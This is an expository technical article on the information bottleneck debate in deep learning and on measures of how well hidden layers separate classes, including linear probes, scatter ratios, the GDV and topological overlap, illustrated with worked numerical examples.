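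If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite. It can be infinite even when the layer discards most of the input. For example, a layer that copied one continuously varying pixel and ignored the rest would have infinite mutual information with the picture. With a finite set of inputs, the true value can fall in networks that use rectified linear units or pooling, because these can give different inputs identical activations.

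An estimate can fall when the true value does not. For example, suppose one layer places the eight inputs from before at positions 0 to 7 along a line, and the next layer moves them into two tight groups.

| | One layer | The next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of class A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Positions of class B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 |
| Occupied bins of width 1 | 8 | 2 |
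| Estimated information about the input | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Estimated information about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| True information about the input | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Within-class scatter divided by between-class scatter | 0.31 | 0.002 |

No information is lost, since every input still has its own position and one could work out the old positions from the new ones. The estimates look like perfect compression, with 2 bits of irrelevant detail gone and the label intact, because the classes formed tighter clusters, as the last row of the table shows. With bins of width 0.05, the estimate is 3 bits at both layers. Multiplying the new positions by 10 would also bring it back to 3 bits with the original bins, even though the next layer could cancel that change by dividing its weights by 10.

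The same thing happens in the small tanh network. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the estimate with smaller bins, the result was close to 12 bits throughout training. They concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering.

Binned estimates can also miss clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per activation in a convolutional network for handwritten digits, but nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own combination of bins in every layer. The estimate therefore barely changed during training, although distances between activations showed that the fully connected layers had pulled images of the same digit together.

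### Activation functions, randomness and overfitting

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). When they replaced tanh with the rectified linear function, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training. They then used a different estimator on larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and again found compression in the tanh layers but not in the rectified linear ones.

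A single unit is enough to explain this. Let the input be a random number from a bell curve, multiplied by a weight $w$ and passed through tanh. When $w$ is small, the outputs stay near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. As $w$ grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the information estimate rises. When $w$ is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all outputs fall in the two outermost bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. Training usually makes weights larger, so the estimate for a tanh unit rises and then falls. A rectified linear unit turns negative values into zero, but its positive outputs keep spreading as $w$ grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

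Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression. They calculated each weight adjustment from the full training set, which removes the randomness of small batches, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from large, consistent adjustments to small, erratic ones also occurred in networks that never compressed.

Compression also did not go together with generalization. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed strongly while overfitting, and networks with only linear units generalized well without compressing.

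One experiment supports a weaker version of the theory. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 inputs that determined the target and 70 irrelevant ones. During training, the hidden layer's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but its total information about the input did not fall. The network reduced its response to the irrelevant inputs while it learned to use the relevant ones, so there was no separate compression phase.

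### The case for adding noise

The theory's authors replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. A better estimator could not settle the dispute, because Saxe and colleagues calculated the mutual information exactly for the linear networks, after assuming a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. The remaining dispute is over whether that assumption, or the choice of bins, has anything to do with how the network works.

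Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already defended such assumptions in their 2017 paper. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible rearrangement of the inputs, so it can't by itself distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. They argued that adding a little noise solves this problem, because the measure then depends on how close an input lies to a class boundary. Binning has a similar effect because it ignores differences too small to matter.

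Saxe and colleagues objected that the networks in these experiments contained no noise or bins in training or in use, so the choice of noise level or bin size is arbitrary. Doubling the weights of one linear layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged, but it moves the representations between the two layers further apart, so a fixed amount of noise hides less information.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding noise, a small random number, to every hidden activation, both in training and in use. This makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. A network for handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5.

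Compression does occur when every layer has noise. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the fifth layer's information about the input rose until the 28th pass through the data and began to fall around the 80th, when the representations started to cluster. Noise makes nearby representations harder to tell apart, so tighter clustering causes a real loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear version of this network and in a tiny network with leaky rectified units, which never level off, so saturating functions like tanh are not the only cause of compression.

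They then trained the noisy tanh network with a constraint that limited the growth of its weights. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. The loss on test data also stayed low, whereas in the unconstrained network it began to rise after about 3,200 passes. The constrained network therefore classified well with almost no compression, although a comparison of two small networks can't show that compression is harmful.

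This method is hard to scale up because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Even for this small network, formally guaranteeing an error within about 10% of the plotted range would have taken 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference.

### A network with invertible layers

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether a classifier has to discard information by building one for ImageNet that keeps all of it until the final classification step. Their network can reconstruct the picture from any hidden layer before that step.

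Each block divides its input into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. It computes some function $F$ of $\tilde{x}$, adds the result to $x$ and swaps the two halves:

$$(x,\ \tilde{x}) \;\rightarrow\; (\tilde{x},\ \ x + F(\tilde{x}))$$

The output contains $\tilde{x}$ unchanged, so one can recompute $F(\tilde{x})$ and subtract it from the other part of the output to recover $x$. The function $F$, in practice a stack of convolutions and rectified linear units, need not be invertible. If $F(u) = u^2$, for example, the pair (0, 3) becomes (3, 9), and (0, −3) becomes (−3, 9). The square is the same in both cases, but the first number differs, so the input can still be recovered.

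Pooling would break this scheme, because the original values cannot be recovered from their average. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore replaced pooling with a rearrangement that sends the four values in each 2 × 2 patch of a map to four separate maps. The maps shrink, but no values are lost. The network averages each map only after the last block, then applies a rectified linear function and computes the 1,000 class scores.

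They trained two versions. The wider one adds channels filled with zeros at the start, and the narrower one keeps the number of values constant from the input to the last block. The table compares them with an ordinary ResNet and with a RevNet, an earlier design that has reversible blocks but also uses pooling.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on ImageNet | Layers invertible up to the final step |
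|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 26 million | 75.3% | No |
| RevNet, 56 layers | 28 million | 74.8% | No |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 181 million | 75.3% | Yes |
| i-RevNet, narrower version | 29 million | 73.3% | Yes |

The wider i-RevNet matched the ResNet's accuracy but had about seven times as many weights. The narrower one had about as many weights as the ResNet and was 2 percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues thought further tuning could probably reduce the gap. When they ran the narrower network backwards to reconstruct ImageNet pictures, the average error was about three millionths of the picture's size, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

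A classifier therefore doesn't have to discard information in its hidden layers to generalize well. Ordinary networks may still discard it, since nothing in their design prevents this.

The classes nevertheless became easier to separate with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues trained linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers on each block's representations for 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose with depth in the i-RevNet much as it did in the ResNet, with the largest jump in the last three layers. At the end of the network, the roughly 200 directions in which the representations varied most were enough for nearly full accuracy.

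The i-RevNet keeps all the detail in a picture, but its last hidden layer responds only weakly to most of it. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the narrower network, whose hidden layers have about 150,000 values each. For a typical picture, they calculated how strongly small changes in different directions affect the last of these layers. 1,000 directions accounted for 80% of the total effect, measured in squared terms, and 10,000 for 97%. Changes in most other directions have so little effect that even slight noise in the last layer would hide them. The i-RevNet contradicts the claim that hidden layers must destroy information, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that they must become less sensitive to irrelevant detail.

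### Information that a classifier can use

Simple classifiers do better on a later layer than on the picture, even though the layer can hold no more information about the label. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of how much a representation helps a restricted set of classifiers, such as all linear ones. This measure can rise from layer to layer.

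Let $\mathcal{V}$ be that set, and let $f[t](y)$ be the probability that classifier $f$ gives to label $y$ after seeing representation $t$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[t](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with guessing without seeing the representation, written $\varnothing$:

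$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T)$$

This quantity equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible classifier. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, training a linear probe with the cross-entropy loss estimates the quantity.

A layer can increase usable information without adding any information. Suppose four equally likely inputs lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the outer two in one class and the inner two in the other. No single threshold separates the classes, and by symmetry the best linear classifier gives both a probability of 0.5 everywhere, so the usable information is 0 bits. Now apply the i-RevNet block from above, with a zero in the first half and $F(u) = u^2$. The inputs become (−3, 9), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 9). A linear boundary at 5 on the second coordinate separates the classes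 perfectly, so the usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit both before and after the block, which discards nothing.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with encrypted messages. An encrypted message determines its plain text, so with unlimited computing power both would be equally informative. The encrypted version is almost useless to any realistic reader, and decrypting it creates usable information. The lion in Alain and Bengio's comparison is easy to see in a picture but very hard to find in a printout of the file's bytes. Both would be equally useful to a program that could decode the file, so usable information depends on who or what is reading.

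Even untrained layers can create some class separation. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to a network for handwritten digits before any training. The probes' error on test digits fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% in the random layers, with the biggest improvement at the first rectified linear function.

Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. If the set of classifiers is simple enough, the estimation error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, even for wide layers. But a low value may reflect the choice of classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with the label but little usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way.

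Probes can also set a lower limit on mutual information, so they are useful for testing compression in models too large for other estimates. Suppose a probe correctly predicts a yes/no property 90% of the time, and both answers are equally common. By Fano's inequality, the layer must then hold at least 0.53 of the 1 bit available. The vision-language models that Fedzechkina and colleagues tested kept information of this kind even when the question didn't require it. Probes on their hidden states could still reliably tell whether a photograph contained a person. When a model may receive any question about a picture, however, the bottleneck objective has no single $Y$, so an ideal layer has no fixed set of details to discard.

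## How class separation is measured at a layer

To measure how well a layer separates the classes, researchers record its activations for a set of labelled inputs. They can fit a classifier to these activations and count its errors, or calculate a score from the distances between the activations. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of layers in opposite orders.

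### Linear probes

A linear probe repeats the network's last step at an earlier layer. For a representation $h$, Alain and Bengio define it as

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ one constant per class. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, using the cross-entropy loss, while the network stays frozen. The result is the probe's error rate, preferably on held-out examples.

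Unlike training the hidden layers of a deep network, fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Two researchers who fit the same probe to the same data should therefore get nearly the same result, as long as both train it for long enough.

Schilling and colleagues object that measuring accuracy at a hidden layer requires adding a classifier there, and that training this classifier changes the representations. The representations change only if the training also updates the original network, and freezing that network prevents this. Schilling and colleagues are right that the accuracy depends on the added classifier as well as on the layer.

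This dependence can make a probe's training accuracy misleading in wide layers. A linear classifier with $D$ inputs can fit any labelling of $D+1$ examples in general position, meaning that no example lies in the flat space spanned by the others. LeNet's first convolution produces 4,704 activations, so a probe there could fit random labels on 4,705 pictures. At the penultimate layer, which has 84 activations, the limit is 85 pictures. A perfect score on a few thousand training pictures would therefore be no evidence that the first layer separates the classes.

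Held-out error reveals this overfitting but doesn't correct for it. An overfitted probe still has a higher held-out error than a linear classifier trained on more examples would have. The early layers of image networks are often the widest, so a comparison between layers can understate how well the early ones separate the classes.

Probes can also take up too much memory. The first few layers of Inception v3 have a few million activations each, so a single probe for ImageNet's 1,000 classes can take up several gigabytes, more than the whole network. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each Inception probe a fixed random subset of the activations. For ResNet-50, they instead averaged each feature map over its height and width, which reduces the last block's 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations to 2,048.

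Averaging discards where in the picture each pattern occurred. It also gives the probes different numbers of inputs, from 256 at the first blocks of ResNet-50 to 2,048 at the last ones, so the extra inputs could explain some of the fall in error along the network. They can't explain all of it, because the error fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 maps. The error also rose by one point where the number of maps doubled from 512 to 1,024.

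When a flexible probe scores well, it can be unclear whether the score reflects the layer's representation or what the probe itself learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, the same wherever it occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. If a probe does almost as well on the control task, its accuracy on the real task is little evidence about the representation.

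The control task works because the same words recur in the held-out text. A photograph usually occurs only once in a dataset, so no probe could predict random labels for held-out photographs. A rough equivalent for images is to train the probe on shuffled labels and measure how well it fits them. If it fits them as closely as the real labels, its training error gives no information about the layer.

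A probe that passes such checks still doesn't show that later layers use the information it detects. Testing this requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which researchers replace a layer's activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, recommends using separation to choose candidate layers and patching to test them.

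Henry's own results show why the second step is needed. Henry followed seven concepts, such as sentiment and negation, through the layers of 35 language models, and predicted that removing a concept would have the greatest effect midway through the layers in which it becomes separable. The experiments did not support this. In some models, the effect was about the same whichever layer Henry chose. These results are only modest evidence, because they come from one independent researcher and the corrected version of the study retracts several claims made in the first.

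### Nearest neighbours and class centres

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled representations, finds the $k$ closest to that of a new input, and chooses the most common label among them. It has no weights to fit, and its boundaries can have any shape. Suppose a layer has one activation, which is −5 for half of class A, 5 for the other half, and 0 for all of class B. A linear probe fails because no single threshold separates these classes, but every example's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

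Irrelevant activations also affect which examples are close, as in the toy layer of coloured shapes, and they can dominate if their values are large. Suppose one activation is 0 for circles and 1 for squares, while another records brightness on a scale from 0 to 100. Unless the stored examples are very dense, a circle's nearest neighbours will be shapes of similar brightness, whether circles or squares. A linear probe could avoid this by giving brightness a weight of zero.

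The nearest-class-centre classifier stores only one point per class, the class mean $\mu_j$, and assigns an input to the class whose mean is closest. Written out, the squared distance is

$$\lVert h-\mu_j\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\mu_j^\top h + \lVert \mu_j\rVert^2$$

Because $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, the nearest class mean is the one with the largest value of $\mu_j^\top h - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_j\rVert^2$. This expression has the same form as a logit of the final linear classifier, with the class mean as the weight vector. The nearest-mean rule is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging instead of training. On the examples used to calculate the means, it can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier.

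It can do much worse, because the means carry no information about the shape of the clouds around them. Take two classes of three points each:

- class P: (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4)
- class Q: (2, 0), (4, 2), (6, 4)

The means are (2, 2) and (4, 2), so the rule places the boundary halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 3. It wrongly assigns (4, 4) to class Q and (2, 0) to class P. But a slanted line separates the classes perfectly, because the first coordinate minus the second is 0 for every point in class P and 2 for every point in class Q. The rule does even worse on the layer with class A at −5 and 5, because both class means are 0 and every input is equally close to them.

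### The trace ratio and separation fuzziness

Error rates become uninformative once they reach zero, since a layer where the classes barely clear each other scores the same as one where they lie far apart. Measures based on scatter keep changing after that point. The simplest is the trace ratio. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, use it in the form

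$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}$$

One measure of class separation at a layer is the total within-class scatter divided by the total between-class scatter. Lower values mean better separation. Multiplying all the activations by the same nonzero constant doesn't change the ratio.

Yaras and colleagues describe this as a simplification of an older measure, separation fuzziness:

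$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+})$$

The superscript + marks the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse because $\Sigma_B$ usually has none. With ten classes, the class means can differ from one another in at most nine directions, while the layer may have thousands. The pseudoinverse inverts the matrix along the directions in which the class means do differ and returns zero along all the others. If $v_i$ are the directions along which the class means spread and $\lambda_i$ is the amount of spread along each, then

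$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}) = \sum_{\lambda_i>0} \frac{v_i^\top \Sigma_W v_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term compares within-class scatter with between-class scatter along one direction. The terms leave out within-class scatter in any direction where all class means have the same value, whereas the trace ratio includes it.

Two invented layers show how much this can matter. In both, two equally likely classes form Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In layer A, each cloud has a variance of 0.04 horizontally and 9 vertically, so the clouds are tall, thin strips. In layer B, the variance is 1 in both directions and the clouds are round. The class means are the same in both layers, which gives

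$$\Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The trace ratio is (0.04 + 9)/1 = 9.04 for layer A and (1 + 1)/1 = 2 for layer B, so by this measure the classes are better separated in layer B. Fuzziness leaves out the vertical scatter and is 0.04 for layer A and 1 for layer B, so by fuzziness the classes are better separated in layer A.

Fuzziness gives the right answer here. In both layers, the best linear boundary is the vertical line through the origin. Each class mean in layer A lies five standard deviations from this line, and the classifier makes about three errors in ten million. In layer B, the distance is one standard deviation, and the classifier gets about 16% of inputs wrong. The vertical spread in layer A accounts for nearly all of the 9.04, but it causes no errors because it only moves points parallel to the boundary.

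For two equally likely Gaussian classes of the same shape, the error of the nearest-class-centre rule depends only on the fuzziness $F$. The error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $-1/\sqrt{F}$. This threshold is −5 when $F = 0.04$ and −1 when $F = 1$.

The best linear classifier can make fewer errors than that rule when the clouds slant. Classes P and Q have a fuzziness of 2.67, considerably worse than layer B's, although a slanted line separates them without error. Fuzziness measures the spread along the line joining the class means and does not reflect that a second activation could cancel this spread.

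Fuzziness can also jump when the class means barely change. Suppose that three classes have means at (−10, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 0), each with a variance of 0.01 in both directions. The classes are extremely well separated, and the fuzziness is 0.00015. Moving the third mean to (0, 0.1) raises the fuzziness to 4.5, although the classes are as easy to tell apart as before. The class means now differ slightly in the vertical direction, so that direction counts in the pseudoinverse, and the formula divides by the tiny between-class variance there. The trace ratio stays at 0.0003. A very large fuzziness may therefore come from a single direction in which the class means are nearly equal.

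Both measures square distances, which makes them sensitive to outliers. If one example in 1,000 lies 100 units from its class mean, it raises a within-class variance of 1 to about 11. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of the related ratio in Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that finds the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter. They add that recalculating this ratio for every layer throughout training takes a lot of computation.

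### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling and colleagues designed the generalized discrimination value (GDV) so that one could compare layers of different widths. The first step puts all activations on the same scale. For example $n$ and activation $d$,

$$s_{n,d} = \frac12\cdot\frac{x_{n,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over all examples. This procedure, called z-scoring, makes the GDV independent of the size and offset of each activation. With $K$ classes and $D$ activations, the GDV is then

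$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k}\bar d(C_k)\;-\;\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<m}\bar d(C_k,C_m)\right]$$

Here $\bar d(C_k)$ is the average distance between two examples of class $k$, and $\bar d(C_k,C_m)$ is the average distance between an example of class $k$ and one of class $m$. The bracket is the typical distance within a class minus the typical distance between classes. Dividing by $\sqrt D$ compensates for the growth of distances with the number of activations. The order of the activations does not affect the measure.

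Shuffling the labels makes the two averages nearly equal, so the GDV is close to 0. The trace ratio for shuffled labels, however, depends on the number of examples per class. With ten classes, it is about 110 for 100 examples per class and about 1,110 for 1,000, because the means of larger groups differ less by chance.

To validate the GDV, Schilling and colleagues generated two Gaussian clusters with means at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The GDV was −0.72 when the variance in each direction was 0.04 and the clusters were clearly apart, and −0.14 when the variance was 1 and they overlapped heavily. In 15-layer networks trained on three image datasets, a lower GDV at the last layer also went with higher test accuracy, though much of that pattern is due to differences in difficulty between the datasets.

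Schilling and colleagues give −1 as the value for perfect separation and say that the measure can be compared across different numbers of classes. The formula supports this only for two classes of equal size. When two such classes have shrunk to single points, z-scoring and halving puts them at −½ and ½ on every activation, one unit apart. With more classes, the points have to share the same total variance. For $K$ equally large classes, the lowest possible value is

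$$-\sqrt{\frac{K}{2(K-1)}}$$

which is about −0.75 for ten classes. Unequal class sizes push the limit the other way. If one of two fully collapsed classes has nine times as many examples as the other, the GDV is −1.67. Comparing layers on one dataset avoids both problems, but a GDV of −0.4 means something different for two classes than for ten.

The GDV does not use class means, which helps when a class forms several clumps. For the layer with class A at −5 and 5 and class B at 0, the trace ratio requires dividing by zero, while the GDV is −0.35.

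Z-scoring also means that rotating the activations can change which layer the GDV favours. In layer A, z-scoring shrinks the noisy vertical activation to the same scale as the informative horizontal one, and the GDV correctly favours layer A, with −0.42 against −0.18 for layer B. Rotating both layers by 45 degrees preserves every distance between points and the accuracy of the best linear classifier, but makes each activation an equal mixture of signal and noise. Z-scoring can then no longer shrink the noise without shrinking the signal, and the GDV favours layer B instead.

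| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | Better separated by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best linear classifier | 0.00003% | 16% | A |
| Trace ratio | 9.04 | 2 | B |
| Separation fuzziness | 0.04 | 1 | A |
| GDV | −0.42 | −0.18 | A |
| GDV after a 45-degree rotation | −0.12 | −0.23 | B |

The rotation leaves the first three rows unchanged. A trained network need not keep class information and noise in separate units, so the GDV partly measures how directions in the representation line up with individual units. Schilling and colleagues' tests also suggest this sensitivity. When they applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets with an average GDV of −0.115, individual values moved up or down by as much as about 0.1, although an invertible linear transformation leaves the best linear classifier's accuracy unchanged.

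The GDV is also limited for comparing layers of different widths. Schilling and colleagues showed that it stayed the same when they embedded their clusters in a larger space by repeating one of the two coordinates, but both coordinates in that test were equally informative about class. In layer A, repeating the noisy vertical coordinate raises the GDV from −0.42 to −0.30, although the copy adds no new noise. A wide layer with many uninformative units can therefore score badly even if a few of its units separate the classes perfectly. A unit that outputs the same value for every input has a standard deviation of zero, so one has to leave it out of the calculation.

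### Measures that do not depend on the coordinates

A network's next layer begins by multiplying the representation by a matrix, so it can undo a rotation or a change of scale. For some purposes, a good measure of class separation should therefore stay the same under such changes. The accuracy of the best linear classifier stays the same, but finding that classifier exactly is very hard when the classes overlap, and its accuracy doesn't show which class is causing the errors.

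Zhang and colleagues begin with the differences $a_i - b_j$ between every example $a_i$ of one class and every example $b_j$ of the other. A flat boundary separates the classes exactly when all these differences lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. When no such plane exists, one can look for the plane with the largest share of differences on one side, which is the largest share of pairs that any single direction can put in the right order. With 5,000 examples in each class, there are 25 million pairs, and finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it.

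This share can exceed the accuracy of the best linear classifier, although they also state a theorem that it never does. For example, if class A has points at 3, 10 and 20 on a line and class B has points at 0, 1 and 5, eight of the nine pairs (89%) are in the right order, and only the pair 3 and 5 is reversed. But any threshold misclassifies at least one of the six points, so the best accuracy is 83%. In layer B from the worked example, the share is 92% and the best accuracy is 84%. The share of ordered pairs is still a sensible measure in its own right.

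Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, take a different approach, in which the two classes have different roles. One is the target, and the boundary must keep every target example on its own side. The measure then counts how many competing examples end up on that side even with the best possible boundary. If $A$ is the target class, $B$ the competing examples and $H$ a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, then

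$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H \supseteq A} |B\cap H|$$

A score of 1 means that a flat boundary separates the two sets perfectly. The score can be negative because intruders can outnumber target examples.

Suppose class A lies at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and class B at 5, 6, 7 and 12. A boundary that keeps all of class A on its left must be at 10 or beyond, which also puts 5, 6 and 7 from class B on the left. The score with A as the target is one minus the fraction of class B on that side, or 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A boundary that keeps all of class B on its right can exclude every class A point except 10, so the score with B as the target is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The difference shows that a stray example of class A sits among class B, which a single accuracy score would not reveal.

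A drawback of the first score is that one point can change it greatly. In the same example, removing the point at 10 would raise the score from 0.25 to 1, although the best linear classifier already gets seven of the eight points right. In a real dataset, one mislabelled picture could have this effect.

Wei and colleagues proved that a linear layer cannot change the score if it maps different inputs to different outputs. Any change across such a layer and the activation function after it must therefore come from the activation function. They used this result to examine a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, trained on 200 classes of small photographs. Each block contains a linear expansion followed by an activation function, a smooth variant of the rectified linear function. In the first block of the fully trained network, their search found a perfect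 boundary for 7 classes before the activation function and for 177 after it. In the second block, the numbers were 173 and 177.

A search can miss a boundary that exists, so the true number before the activation function could be higher than 7. The result suggests that the early activation functions make the classes much easier to separate, but Wei and colleagues tested only the training pictures, so it provides no evidence about new ones.

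### How far the classes overlap

No measure based on a flat boundary fully describes how the point clouds of two classes meet. A probe's perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the classes are far apart or nearly touching, or where they come close. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) uses a tool from topology to measure the overlap itself at many scales.

The method places a ball of radius $r$ around every representation in both classes. The classes overlap wherever a ball from one class intersects a ball from the other. As $r$ grows, pieces of this overlap region appear, spread and merge. At each radius, the method calculates the region's Euler characteristic, which in two dimensions is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. It then adds up the absolute values over a range of radii to get one number for the pair of classes.

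This number is hard to interpret alone, so Majhi shuffles the two classes' labels 199 times, recalculates the number after each shuffle, and divides the original by the average of the shuffled values. This interaction quotient is close to 1 when the labels make no difference and approaches 0 when the classes hardly overlap. On the raw pixels of handwritten digits, it was 0.61 for the pair 4 and 9, and 0.05 for 0 and 1. The shuffles also provide a significance test, which most published curves of class separation lack.

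The Euler characteristic is 0 when there is no overlap, but also when the overlap is ring-shaped, since a ring is one piece with one hole (1 − 1 = 0). Majhi guards against this by checking the smallest distance between the classes, because the balls must meet once their radius exceeds half that distance. This check rejected none of the results in 52,650 measurements.

Majhi also tested, on the same digits, how well the quotient and three simpler measures predicted which pairs of classes a classifier confuses. The rank correlation was 0.83 for both the quotient and the error of a linear probe, 0.86 for the share of an example's five nearest neighbours that belong to the other class, and 0.74 for a ratio of between-class to within-class scatter. Counting neighbours therefore ranks pairs of classes at least as well as the quotient does, and is much simpler.

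The topological measure can also test whether three classes overlap jointly in a way that can't be detected from the pairs alone. In three trained image networks, the joint quotient was no higher than the largest of the three pairwise quotients in 97% of cases. The same was true in 83% of cases for data with no class structure, so the 97% alone is weak evidence, but the joint quotients were also much lower relative to the pairwise ones than in the unstructured data. Adding the joint quotient to the pairwise ones did not improve predictions of the networks' errors either, so the pairwise quotients seem to be enough for these networks.

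Any measure based on distance can increase simply because the representations spread out, which Majhi initially failed to account for. Majhi first compared successive stages of training using the unnormalized overlap, which has the units of a length. Of 12,375 comparisons, 5,633 were statistically significant, and all 1,125 significant changes during the first pass through the data appeared to show the classes becoming more entangled. In fact, the overlap had grown because the representations had spread out. After Majhi divided the overlap by the largest radius considered, 2,707 changes were significant, and three-quarters of them were decreases.

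Removing the scale also made the measure less informative about test accuracy. Across 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the quotients explained only about a third of the variation in test accuracy, while features based on the unnormalized overlap explained 94%. Linear probes and other standard measures together explained 99%, and adding the topological measures did not improve on this.

The calculation becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions, so Majhi first reduces each layer to the five directions with the most variance. This can bring representations closer together but never further apart, so the classes may look more entangled than they are. In the extreme case of Layer A, the variance is greatest in the vertical direction, so reducing the layer to one dimension this way would keep all of the noise and remove all separation between the classes.

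### Choosing among the measures

All of these measures need class labels, but they differ in how much fitting they involve and how suitable they are for comparing narrow and wide layers.

| Measure | Needs labels | Needs training | Comparable across widths | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes, one classifier per layer | Only if every probe has enough examples for its number of inputs | Overfits wide layers |
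| k nearest neighbours | Yes | No | Partly, since noisy units distort distances | Large irrelevant activations decide which examples are close |
| Nearest class centre | Yes | No, only averages | Mostly | Ignores the shape of the clouds |
| Trace ratio | Yes | No | Partly, since noisy units raise it | Counts scatter that causes no errors |
| Separation fuzziness | Yes | No | Mostly | Jumps when class means nearly agree in one direction |
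| GDV | Yes | No | Partly, since noisy units weaken it | Changes when the representation rotates |
| Share of ordered pairs | Yes | Yes, a search for the best direction | Only with enough examples for the width | Can exceed the best linear accuracy |
| Directional separability | Yes | Yes, a search for the best boundary | Only with enough examples for the width | One outlier can change it drastically |
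| Topological quotient | Yes | No, but it needs many shuffles | Yes, after reduction to the same number of dimensions | The reduction can remove the direction that separates the classes |

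## How class separation changes from the first layer to the last

In most published measurements, later layers separate the classes better than earlier ones, but researchers disagree about which layers increase separation the most. Linear probes on ResNet-50 improve fastest in the second half of the network, while in small fully connected networks the GDV can stay flat for several layers before it falls. Under a law from 2022, every layer contributes equally. Differences in measures, data and training explain some of the disagreement.

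### Probe errors in ResNet-50

Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fitted linear probes to its input and to the output of each of its 16 blocks. The blocks form four stages, and the number of feature maps doubles from each stage to the next. The table lists the probes' error rates on held-out photographs. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

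| Stage | Feature maps | Probe error after each successive block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| First | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| Second | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| Third | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| Fourth | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error falls at 15 of the 16 steps and rises by one percentage point at the other. It falls faster in the later blocks, by 23 points over the first seven and 45 over the last nine. The classes may be easier to separate in the raw pixels than the 99% error at the input suggests. If Alain and Bengio averaged the input over its height and width, as they did with the later maps, the input probe received only three numbers per photograph, the average red, green and blue.

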